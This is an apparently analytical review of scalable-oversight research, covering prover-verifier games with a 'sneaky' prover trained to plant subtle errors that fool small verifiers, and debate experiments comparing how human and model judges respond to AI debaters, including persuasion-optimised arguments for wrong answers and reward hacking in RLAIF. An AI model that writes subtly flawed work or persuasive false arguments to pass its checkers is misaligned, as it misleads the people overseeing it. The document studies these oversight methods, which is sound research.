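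In the same pilot, contractors also judged solutions from the prover trained only for approval, and their accuracy on those didn't change significantly over three rounds. Strong fatigue should have lowered accuracy on both sets of solutions. Fatigue could still explain the sneaky result if the approval-only solutions were getting easier to check at the same time, but the two effects would have to cancel out. This is weak evidence because the pilot had only 10 people, but it makes me lean slightly towards thinking that the sneaky solutions did get harder to catch.

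The solutions themselves make a decline plausible. On the Shawna problem, the round 1 sneaky solution that OpenAI printed multiplies 9 by 5 and gets 36, which most adults would notice. The round 3 solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, but all its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to catch the error.

Contractors may also have recognized early sneaky solutions by their style. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess which prover had written a solution. By the end of the first round it was almost always right, but in the last round it did little better than chance. If contractors had been relying on the same differences in style, they would have lost that help as the two provers came to write alike.

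Some late sneaky solutions would still fool few people. In one problem from round 3, Bart burns five logs a day from the start of November to the end of February, and the question is how many trees he must cut down if each gives 75 pieces of firewood. In the sneaky solution, November has 11 days, 28 minus 11 is 14 days, and 70 divided by 75 is 16.67. The small verifier gave this a high score. An adult could reject it for any one of these errors, so the verifier and the contractors didn't miss all the same things.

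Kirchner and colleagues count the sneaky result as evidence for transfer, since solutions that were harder for small verifiers to catch were also harder for people. If the pilot is right, this suggests that people and small verifiers share some weaknesses. The result is less comforting for oversight, because the verifiers had learned from earlier sneaky solutions, while the people had no such training and did worse. This training would make it harder for a person to check the work of a model that might be trying to mislead, even though the verifier would get better at it.

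How much this matters depends on how the sneaky prover is used after training. A developer could deploy the model only in its helpful role, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky role to produce flawed examples for training models that write critiques. But both roles share the same weights, so the deployed model would also have learned to write subtle errors.

### Training only for the verifier's approval

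Approval-only training, the version closest to ordinary RLHF, also made verifiers more robust in several tests. For example, later verifiers were better at picking a correct solution from equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. But contractors in the pilot were not significantly better at judging solutions from later rounds than earlier ones.

If this result holds up, it shows that a change can make a small verifier more reliable without helping people. It would also suggest that the benefit in the main campaign came from the design of the game, with its sneaky role and rewards for correctness, and not just from writing for a weak reader. A developer who trains against the scores of a small judge model would then have little reason to expect people to get better at checking solutions.

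But the proxy gain was doubtful for the verifier that people's results depend on, which was about a thousandth of the prover's size. Kirchner and colleagues found that approval-only training helped verifiers this small less than those between about three thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's size, and that the small ones sometimes became easier to exploit. The improvement in picking correct solutions was in a verifier three times as large. So the pilot may have found no human gain partly because there was little proxy gain to transfer.

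The contractors also judged solutions from the end of each round, when the prover was mostly writing wrong solutions that scored well. Solutions from halfway through a round might have given a different result. The study could also have missed a small improvement if the contractors grew tired, or a decline if they learned as they worked. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they don't have enough evidence of a benefit to people, which seems right.

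The human evidence covers only two verifier sizes. The main campaign used a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, and the pilot included one as large as the prover. It is unknown whether a verifier somewhat larger or smaller than the main campaign's would have served people better.

### Easy problems and a legible starting point

The contractors could have solved these problems themselves and were limited mainly by time, whereas the small verifier was limited by ability. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about competent people in a hurry than about people checking work they couldn't do. On a research-level proof, for example, a person may not know the relevant mathematics, and clearer writing may not make up for that. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that grade-school solutions are quite standardised, so readers know roughly what a good one looks like.

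People could also check the prover's solutions well before this training began. Its initial training had included human-written derivations and some of the dataset's own training problems. Because the solutions were already legible, there was limited room for improvement, and the natural goal was to preserve that legibility. Every version of the training also included a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This gave both the helpful-prover and correctness-only runs some pull towards human-like writing, so it can't explain why the helpful prover did better.

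It is unclear how the game would affect a model whose reasoning is already hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training from a model without the extra maths text and saw similar dynamics between prover and verifier, but they report no human tests of that model. All their models came from the GPT-4 family, so it is also unclear whether training a prover and verifier from different families would produce text that people find easy to check.

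### Later work has not repeated the human tests

Kirchner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that legibility to humans is what ultimately matters, and called for more extensive human studies. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication with people, or a later experiment that trains a model to write for a small verifier and then has people check the results.

The closest thing to a replication is the single-prover baseline that Kim and Lee built for *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, using openly available Llama and Qwen models. As in the original training, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through, and by round 4 the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores within the allotted training. This is some evidence that the contest between prover and verifier works similarly outside the GPT-4 family, but it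 adds nothing to the 2024 campaign's evidence on whether people benefit.

Other research on legibility has mostly studied models as readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, define legibility by how much a weak model's answers improve when it reads a stronger model's reasoning. They argue that definitions based on human judgments or strong model judges may be less relevant when the reader is much weaker than the writer and checking must use few resources. That makes sense for studying automated monitors, but it leaves out the comparison with people. Participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) rated how easy several kinds of reasoning were to understand, but none of the reasoning came from a model trained to satisfy a small verifier.

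## Do debaters chosen to persuade a model judge also help human judges?

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy by as many points as it raised a model judge's. A model had also selected the debaters' arguments, picking the drafts it rated most persuasive. This selection tailors the arguments to a proxy, and the evidence that it helped people is much weaker than the evidence that debate itself did.

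### A debate about a story the judge can't read

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used science fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to 1970s, because their judges were unlikely to have read them. Each story was around 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They kept only questions that all earlier readers with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had answered incorrectly. One debater argued for the correct answer, and the other argued for the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

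The debaters see the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debate. A debate lasts three rounds, and in each round both debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant gets 300 words per round, so the judge reads about as much either way.

Debaters can quote the story. A program checks whether each quote matches the text exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation, and labels it verified or unverified. The instructions tell judges to trust only verified quotes.

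The main model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model that did the debating. It was weaker than the debaters only because it couldn't read the story, whereas the verifier in the maths experiment was a much smaller model than the prover. The human judges couldn't read the story either. They earned an hourly wage and had four weeks for the 47 test questions, and Khan and colleagues describe no time limit on individual questions. Across the project's 6,476 judgments, people spent an average of over nine minutes on each, far longer than the contractors spent on each maths solution.

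Earlier studies had tried debate on the same dataset with people as both debaters and judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found that judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy when people argued, but the study found no difference between the two when GPT-4 argued.

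### How a model chooses the arguments

Khan and colleagues used best-of-n selection to make their debaters more persuasive without training them. In each round, a debater writes 16 drafts. GPT-4-Turbo, which can't see the story at this stage, reads each draft beside a placeholder reply in which the opponent merely insists on being right, then estimates the probability that the debater's answer is correct. Only the draft with the highest probability goes into the debate.

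Selection for persuading the model judge applies to both debaters, including the one defending the wrong answer, and never uses the answer key. It could therefore make the right answer easier to find or the wrong one more convincing.

To see which happened, the researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. They summarised the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected share of debates that the first one wins is

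1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so equal ratings mean 50%, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. Debaters generally did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the model judge was more accurate if the debater had a high rating.

In consultancy, selection instead lowered the judge's accuracy, because it made consultants more persuasive mainly when they were wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. Text that a model finds more persuasive can therefore make that model less accurate, unless an opponent answers it.

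The tournament's debaters also differed in which language model they used and in how much selection their arguments went through. The language model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, so much of the link between ratings and accuracy may come from better models writing better arguments, whoever judges them.

### What people and models gained

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and gave them a week of practice with feedback, then a week of harder questions without it. They kept 21 of them, based on how often each person agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, split between debate and consultancy, and never learned whether they were right.

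| Help the judge received | Model accuracy | Model gain | Human accuracy | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | – | 60% | – |
| Consultancy | 54% | 6 points | 78% | 18 points |
| Debate | 76% | 28 points | 88% | 28 points |

Debate reduced the error rate proportionally more for people (by 70%, from 40% to 12%) than for the model (by 54%, from 52% to 24%).

The exact match between the two 28-point gains is partly luck. People can't forget a question they have already seen, so the researchers measured unaided human accuracy on a separate set of 24 questions. People scored 60% on these, above the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because some of the questions were easier to guess. If unaided people would have scored between 50% and 65% on the 47 test questions, the true human gain was between 23 and 38 points, which is still large.

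The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because people judged both on the same 47 questions, with random assignment. People were more accurate with debate, whether they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) or could question the models between rounds (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debate.

The model judge was a poor guide to how people would handle consultancy. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. The model scored only slightly above that, while people's margin over 50% was three times as large. In consultancy, 74% of people's errors happened because they couldn't get the consultant to reveal the key evidence. Only 14% involved a judge who went along with a wrong consultant despite having seen no plausible evidence.

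People don't always resist a lone persuader this well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued with people for true and false claims, and were equally persuasive for both when people started out unsure. Khan and colleagues' judges may have done better because they had practice and quotes they could trust.

### Did people benefit from the selection, or only from debate?

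The 28-point gains are measured against a baseline of no help, and GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments in the debates, so the gains combine the effects of debate and selection. To find out whether selecting arguments that persuade a model also helps human judges, researchers would need to compare selected and unselected debates with the same debater and questions.

Khan and colleagues didn't run that comparison with people, but their preparatory work comes fairly close. Before the main test they ran seven smaller human experiments, changing the setup as they went:

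- The first used GPT-4 debaters with no selection.
- Later ones switched to GPT-4-Turbo and chose the best of four drafts, at first with a GPT-3.5 model as the selector and then with an untuned version of GPT-4.
- One used no best-of-n selection, but had a model criticise each argument so that the debater could revise it.

In all of these experiments, people who read finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time. They were right 88% of the time in the main test, which used the strongest selection. So there is no sign that selection made people more accurate.

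This is not good evidence that selection does nothing for human judges, either. The experiments used different questions, prompts, models and word limits. Human judges were also close to the best accuracy they could reach. Readers with access to the full text get 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, though Khan and colleagues expect that figure to be higher on the clearer questions they picked. A benefit of three or four percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

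Other evidence also suggests that debate can work without selection. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated the experiment on a small budget with debaters he had not optimised for persuasiveness, and debate still helped. Prompts may matter more than selection. Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 without selection and saw no advantage for debate over consultancy. Debate did have an advantage in the first of the preparatory experiments, which came later and used the same version of GPT-4, also without selection. Michael and colleagues had suspected that they hadn't worked on their prompt enough.

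### Three debaters that model judges rated far apart

Khan and colleagues also checked whether the ratings from model judges predict how well human judges do. They gave the human judges debates and consultancies from two lower-rated debaters and compared the results with those from the main test.

| Debater | Drafts per argument | Rating from model judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 | 141 |
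| Claude 2.1 | 4 | 79 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 | −60 |

The Elo ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 59% of its debates against Claude with model judges, and Claude would win about 69% against GPT-3.5. If human judges' accuracy followed the ratings, it should drop slightly from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude and more from Claude to GPT-3.5.

People were most accurate with GPT-4-Turbo. With Claude and GPT-3.5, they were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, but their accuracy was nearly the same for both, despite the 139-point gap between them. Khan and colleagues infer that people would rank the debaters differently, and that people and models "differ in what they are persuaded by".

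That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Its 519 judgments were divided between two debaters, in both debate and consultancy, so an even split would leave about 130 debate judgments for each debater. If accuracy was around 80%, the difference between the debaters would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and more if people tended to get the same questions wrong.

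A real difference could easily go undetected with a margin that wide. Suppose accuracy falls linearly as the rating falls, and is 9 points lower with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy with Claude would then be about 3 points lower than with GPT-4-Turbo and about 6 points higher than with GPT-3.5. With this many judgments, a true gap of 6 points could often show up as a tie.

Another problem is that the two weaker debaters argued over 32 new questions, while GPT-4-Turbo's results came from the 47 in the main test. If the new questions happened to be harder, people would have done worse with both weaker debaters, producing the same pattern as the one reported. Still, accuracy had varied by only six points across all the earlier sets of questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

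Judges' accuracy also doesn't show how persuasive each debater is. Each debater argued against a copy of itself, so people never chose between Claude and GPT-3.5. Two debaters could leave people equally accurate even if one would usually beat the other. The consultancies are more relevant because a persuasive consultant convinces people whether it is right or wrong. People found both weaker models much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and the weaker models' results were again similar. That fits the researchers' inference better than the debate results do, but it comes from the same small sample.

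Even if the tie is real, it may not reflect a general difference between people and models, because the model judges also disagreed with each other. The ratings of 141, 79 and −60 combine three model judges. Among the tournament's 20 debaters, GPT-4-Turbo ranked this Claude debater 9th and this GPT-3.5 debater 16th, while GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked them 13th and 14th. People's near-tie may therefore be closer to the weaker judge's ranking than to the stronger judge's. The two judges also read the same transcripts of a match between GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts and Claude with one. The GPT-3.5 judge gave GPT-3.5 the win in 53% of the debates, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge did so in 42%.

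A little evidence also suggests that people and model judges often agree. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), three student volunteers each judged 50 debates between a small and a large version of Llama 2, and their verdicts matched the earlier results 81.3% of the time. But one debater was much stronger than the other, so many of the debates may have been easy to judge.

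The test with three ratings is decent evidence that a large difference in debater quality, as rated by model judges, also affects human judges' accuracy. It can't show whether smaller differences do too. It also doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the three debaters were different language models, and the lowest-rated one had as many drafts to choose from as the highest-rated one.

### What happens when a different model chooses the arguments?

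In the main experiment with model judges, the same model selected the arguments and judged them. Human judges always read arguments chosen to suit a different judge. Khan and colleagues created a similar mismatch between models by having GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, select the arguments while GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge.

The judge was less accurate than when it had selected the arguments itself, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences. If they are right, even less of the gain may transfer to people, since two versions of GPT-4 presumably have more in common with each other than either has with a person.

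But GPT-4-Base may simply be bad at selecting arguments. It is so biased towards one answer position that it always predicted the answer labelled A when the researchers tried to use it to measure confidence. A selector like that would pick worse arguments for any judge, even one that shared its preferences. The researchers also assumed that changing the selector didn't change each debater's rating, which may not be true. A fairer test would use two selectors of similar quality and have each model judge both sets of debates.

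Other results suggest that the gain partly carries over to new judges. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were also more accurate with higher-rated debaters when they judged debates whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had selected. Some of this must come from the debaters being better models. Some of the selected arguments were also less persuasive to the new judges. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts came 4th when GPT-4-Turbo judged the tournament, but 7th when Claude 2.1 did and 8th when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Khan and colleagues again think the likely cause is that the selector and the judge no longer matched.

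It seems reasonable to expect that for human judges, too, some of the benefit of selection is general and some is specific to the selector. How much is general is unknown, because nobody had people judge the same debates with arguments chosen by two different selectors.

### Both kinds of judge relied on the same quotes

The verified quotes may explain much of why people and the model had such similar gains. Whatever else a debater wrote, a verified quote gave both judges actual text from the story. Seeing the sentence that settles the question can help both a person and a model, even if their weaknesses are very different.

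The human judges' own reports and their mistakes both fit this. Sixteen of the 21 judges filled in a feedback form partway through the project, and 81% of those sixteen said they relied mostly on quotes. When judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the debater arguing for the right answer had used quotes badly in 67% of cases, often by not quoting a sentence in the story that would have settled the matter.

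The model judge depended on quotes as well. Khan and colleagues tested it on debates with quotes alone, arguments alone, and both. It was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, where a debater defending the wrong answer could make things up. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered its accuracy because the arguments gave the wrong side more ways to persuade. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because they thought people would find that format more natural to read. They didn't repeat this test with human judges, so it isn't known whether people would also do better with quotes alone.

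Selection may also have worked through the quotes. Debaters whose arguments were selected or revised used more verified quotes on average, and stronger debaters preferred longer ones. If GPT-4-Turbo mostly picked drafts with better evidence, its choices should help a human reader for the same reason they helped the model. There is less reason to expect this if it picked drafts for their tone or confident wording.

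The model judge initially gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions before it discounted the unverified ones. A selector with the original fault might have favoured drafts full of invented quotes, which human judges would have seen highlighted in yellow as unverified and could have ignored. The researchers also set word limits and judged each debate in both answer orders, to offset the model's biases towards length and position. So the model was a good stand-in for people partly because the researchers had corrected some of the ways it differed from them.

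Some debates may also have been easy for both human and model judges. Models trained to be honest sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so any judge would know which answer to choose. Khan and colleagues tried to make concessions rarer by using better prompts and more plausible wrong answers. Any remaining concessions would have raised both human and model accuracy without making either better at judging arguments.

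The model judge's gain seems to depend on the debaters having a text that the judge can't see. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried ordinary exam-style questions, with GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that stronger debaters made the model judge slightly more accurate on tasks with a hidden text, but debater strength made much less difference on tasks without one, where the judge could rely on its own knowledge.

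The equal gains for people and models are therefore evidence only about cases where the judge lacks facts and the debaters can supply facts that a program has checked. A person overseeing a more capable model may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the core difficulty is designing studies that imitate this gap, and stresses the need for more experiments with people. Carro and colleagues have since run such an experiment, using a difference in ability instead of a hidden text.

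Other work on QuALITY has optimised debaters further, with models as judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win rather than only picking their best drafts, which made a specially trained model judge more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also optimised debate strategies to persuade a model judge. Training can push a debater much further towards a judge's preferences than choosing among 16 drafts can, so the 2024 results from people judging mildly selected debaters may not predict how well people would judge these more optimised debaters.

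## When do people and model judges respond differently to the same kind of debate?

When Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people became more accurate but most of the models did not. A developer who tested these debates only on model judges would have underestimated how much the debates help people, and with the smallest models might have concluded that debate makes judges less accurate. However, the stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without the debates, so they had few errors to correct, which explains much of their apparent failure to benefit.

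### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technical topics such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and exoplanets. Each debater argued for one statement over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debates involved no hidden text or verified quotes, so the judges were at a disadvantage only in knowledge or ability.

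One pair of statements is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned these flights and so held back an existing market. According to the false one, it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. The debater defending the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could point to Concorde.

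The debaters were told to persuade, but the researchers did not train them or pick their most persuasive drafts, so the arguments were not tailored to any judge. The experiment therefore tests whether people and models benefit equally from the debate format, but it can't show whether people benefit from arguments tailored to a model judge through training or selection.

The human judges were 507 online participants in five conditions:

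- questioning a consultant
- reading a debate
- reading a debate, then answering a question about a different claim on the same topic
- reading a debate, then discussing it with other people
- reading a debate, then discussing it with two models

Participants first gave their view on the general topic, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong views. Participants then chose between the two specific statements before and after the debate or consultancy. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, so the results apply better to careful readers than to hurried ones.

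### How much did people gain?

In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

The debates evidently helped the main group, though 16 points is probably an overestimate. The other four groups began between 50% and 52%, although they had done the same things up to that point, so the main group's lower start may have been bad luck, and some of its rise could be a return to normal. But if people had only been guessing again, those who were right would have switched about as often as those who were wrong. Instead, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one.

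Combining the main group with the two discussion groups, who also read a debate and answered again before any discussion began, gives a better estimate. These 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (margin of error about 5). The gain was smallest, at just under 4 points, in the group that later discussed the debate with models.

Consultancy changed many people's minds without making them more accurate overall. Of the 41 people who started out right, 18 switched, as did 16 of the 39 who started out wrong. People in Khan and colleagues' experiment had done much better with a lone consultant.

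### The stronger models had few errors to correct

Carro and colleagues used eight models as judges. The table shows the judges' results when the researchers had not told them what to believe. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, which the paper does not break down this way for the three smallest models.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
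|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, three groups combined | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
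| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

People's accuracy rose by more percentage points than any model's. But three of the five stronger models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and all five lost a smaller share of their right answers than the combined human groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 errors, but its accuracy didn't rise because it also lost 11 of its 180 right answers. These correction rates are based on too few errors to show that models revise their views better than people, but they are enough to show that the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too strong for several of the models.

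The statistical tests don't settle whether people and models respond differently either. Only two of the eight changes were significant, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss. A significant gain in people and a non-significant change in a model don't establish that the two differ, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of people against models. The published counts allow a rough comparison if we treat every judgment as independent. The combined human groups gained about 5 points more than GPT-5.2, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so those two may not differ at all. The human groups' change was about 16 points better than Claude Sonnet 4's, with a similar margin, so that difference is probably real even though Claude's own decline wasn't significant (p = 0.068).

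Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most people reading about supersonic flight policy learned something from the mention of Concorde, while a large model's training data almost certainly included that fact. If this is right, people and strong models respond differently partly because they know different things, and the difference would shrink on questions that neither can answer.

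Another idea is that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that on tasks without a hidden text, debate made model judges little more accurate than answering directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The results for models fit this idea fairly well, since Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater and the three smallest models too far behind it. People fit it less well, because they still benefited from debate although they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters, at least in knowledge of these topics. This is a reason to doubt that people can be placed on a scale from small models to large ones.

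### Small models preferred whoever spoke first

Much of the small models' decline came from the order of the arguments. Every debate appeared in two versions, with the true side first in one and second in the other. After the debate, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Llama scored 74.4% without any debate, so the same debates seemed to help or harm it depending on which side came first.

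Showing each debate in both speaking orders stops position bias from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy, because a judge that always believes the first speaker scores 50%. A researcher who used Llama or Gemma as a proxy would mostly have measured a fault in how the model reads transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable preference for either position.

### What happened when the researchers gave models a belief

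To bring the models' starting accuracy closer to people's, the researchers told them what to believe about each general topic, and these beliefs were right half the time. This lowered the five stronger models' starting accuracy to 50–54%, which removed most of the difference between models and people in how much they could improve.

From that starting point, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points, almost exactly as much as the combined human groups, and GPT-4o gained 7.1. Both gains were significant. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by less than two points. Among the smaller models, Qwen did worst, falling from 63.1% to 43.8%.

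The same model could look like a good or a bad stand-in for human judges depending on its instructions. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief and barely changed with one, while GPT-4o did the reverse. If the human gain is 10 points, the transfer ratio for GPT-5.2 is about 1.8 without a belief and about 10 with one, because its gain with a belief is only one point. Other models got worse, so they had no proxy gain to transfer.

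People and models with the same belief also behaved differently, which the averages don't show. In the main human group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who started with the wrong general view, and from 62% to 70% among those who started with the right one. The debates strengthened whichever belief GPT-5.2 had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% with a right belief and fell from 17% to 6% with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy moved in the same directions, but by less. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more like people, because its accuracy improved with both kinds of belief, though from only 4% to 20% when the belief was wrong.

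However, the models were told what to believe, which is different from believing it. The prompt told them to stay in character, ignore their general knowledge and change their minds only if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons, so a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following instructions. Before the debate, the models' answers matched their assigned beliefs 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their own beliefs 67% of the time. This suggests that the characters the models played were more consistent than real people are. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have seemed contradictory.

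Debate produced no significant gain with any of the other methods used to induce beliefs in the three smallest models, including demographic descriptions and direct changes to the models' internal activity. It is unknown whether these models would have responded more like people if they had really held the beliefs.

### Confidence and groups of judges

People who had read a debate were more accurate when they were confident. They were right in 61% of all their answers, but in 75% of those they gave with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could choose to trust only these high-confidence verdicts, but would have to set aside nearly three quarters of the total. For panels of Claude judges with assigned beliefs, confidence mostly reflected whether the answer matched the assigned belief. When that belief was wrong, the judges were less confident in their right answers than in their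 wrong ones.

Relying on human confidence is risky, because consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, without making them more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident after consultancy, so measuring only Claude's confidence would not have revealed the problem.

People also gained more from voting than model judges did. When individual human judges were sorted into groups of three, the accuracy of their majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of three Claude judges with assigned beliefs went from 50.5% to 53.8%, not a significant gain, and using seven judges didn't clearly help. The human result reuses verdicts from the groups described above, so it isn't independent evidence that debate works. But it suggests that several copies of one model are a poor substitute for several people, since the copies tend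 to make the same mistakes.

### COVID-19 claims gave a different picture

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also compared people with models in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and the two performed equally well. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. As in the later experiment, nobody optimised the debaters for a judge.

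Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). People with mainstream and sceptical views both gained about 7 points from debate. After consultancy, people with mainstream views were less accurate and people with sceptical views were slightly more accurate. There were 448 sessions of each kind, but each person judged several claims, so the figures are less certain than they would be with 448 independent sessions.

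After debate, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, both very close to people's accuracy. This doesn't show that the models gained as much as people did, because the comparison doesn't give the models' accuracy before debate. The advantage of debate over consultancy can be compared, and it was about half as large for people (10 points) as for Qwen (19 points), a transfer ratio of about 0.5.

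In the later experiment, debate made the small model Qwen2.5-7B less accurate and people more accurate. Qwen's error as a proxy for people was therefore in opposite directions in the two studies. The studies differ in their debaters, claims and comparisons, and only the COVID-19 debates came with sources. Even so, a researcher couldn't use Qwen's bias in one study to correct its results in the other.

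### Human-like personas made models more accurate, but hardly more human

Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o judge more like their participants by giving it personas that matched individual participants' age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, its accuracy after debate rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona and could adapt to it.

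Giving GPT-4o a persona didn't bring its verdicts on debates any closer to people's. It gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of cases without a persona and 66.1% with one. The paper still presents its results with personas as a promising sign for automated oversight.

Even those figures overstate the resemblance, because two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people about 10 points more often than that. With a persona, its higher accuracy alone would produce agreement of about 61%, and it agreed with people only about 5 points more often than that. Personas did raise agreement in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

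Rahman and colleagues also ran debates about climate claims, but only with model judges. Those results may show that the method works for model judges on another topic, but they can't show whether people respond the same way.

### Agreeing on the order but not on the score

Model judges can also rank arguments much as people do but score them differently. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models score 631 debate speeches that 15 people each had already rated on a scale from 1 to 5. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. Many larger ones ranked the speeches similarly to people but gave them lower scores. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave speeches by human experts a score of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human score.

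These scores measure how good an opening speech is, so they don't measure which judges would spot a false claim. But a difference in standards would matter for accept-or-reject verdicts, because a stricter judge accepts fewer solutions.

Sternlicht and colleagues found that five strong model judges scored speeches by the much newer GPT-4.1 above those by human experts, but the study had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches. Since the same kinds of judge had given unusually low scores to older machine-written text, it's hard to guess whether people would also rate the GPT-4.1 speeches above the experts'.

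### Training debaters against a weak model judge

In 2026, researchers began using debate to train capable models on difficult tasks, with other models as judges. Before *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but with a model as the rater. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the answers and did not change during training.

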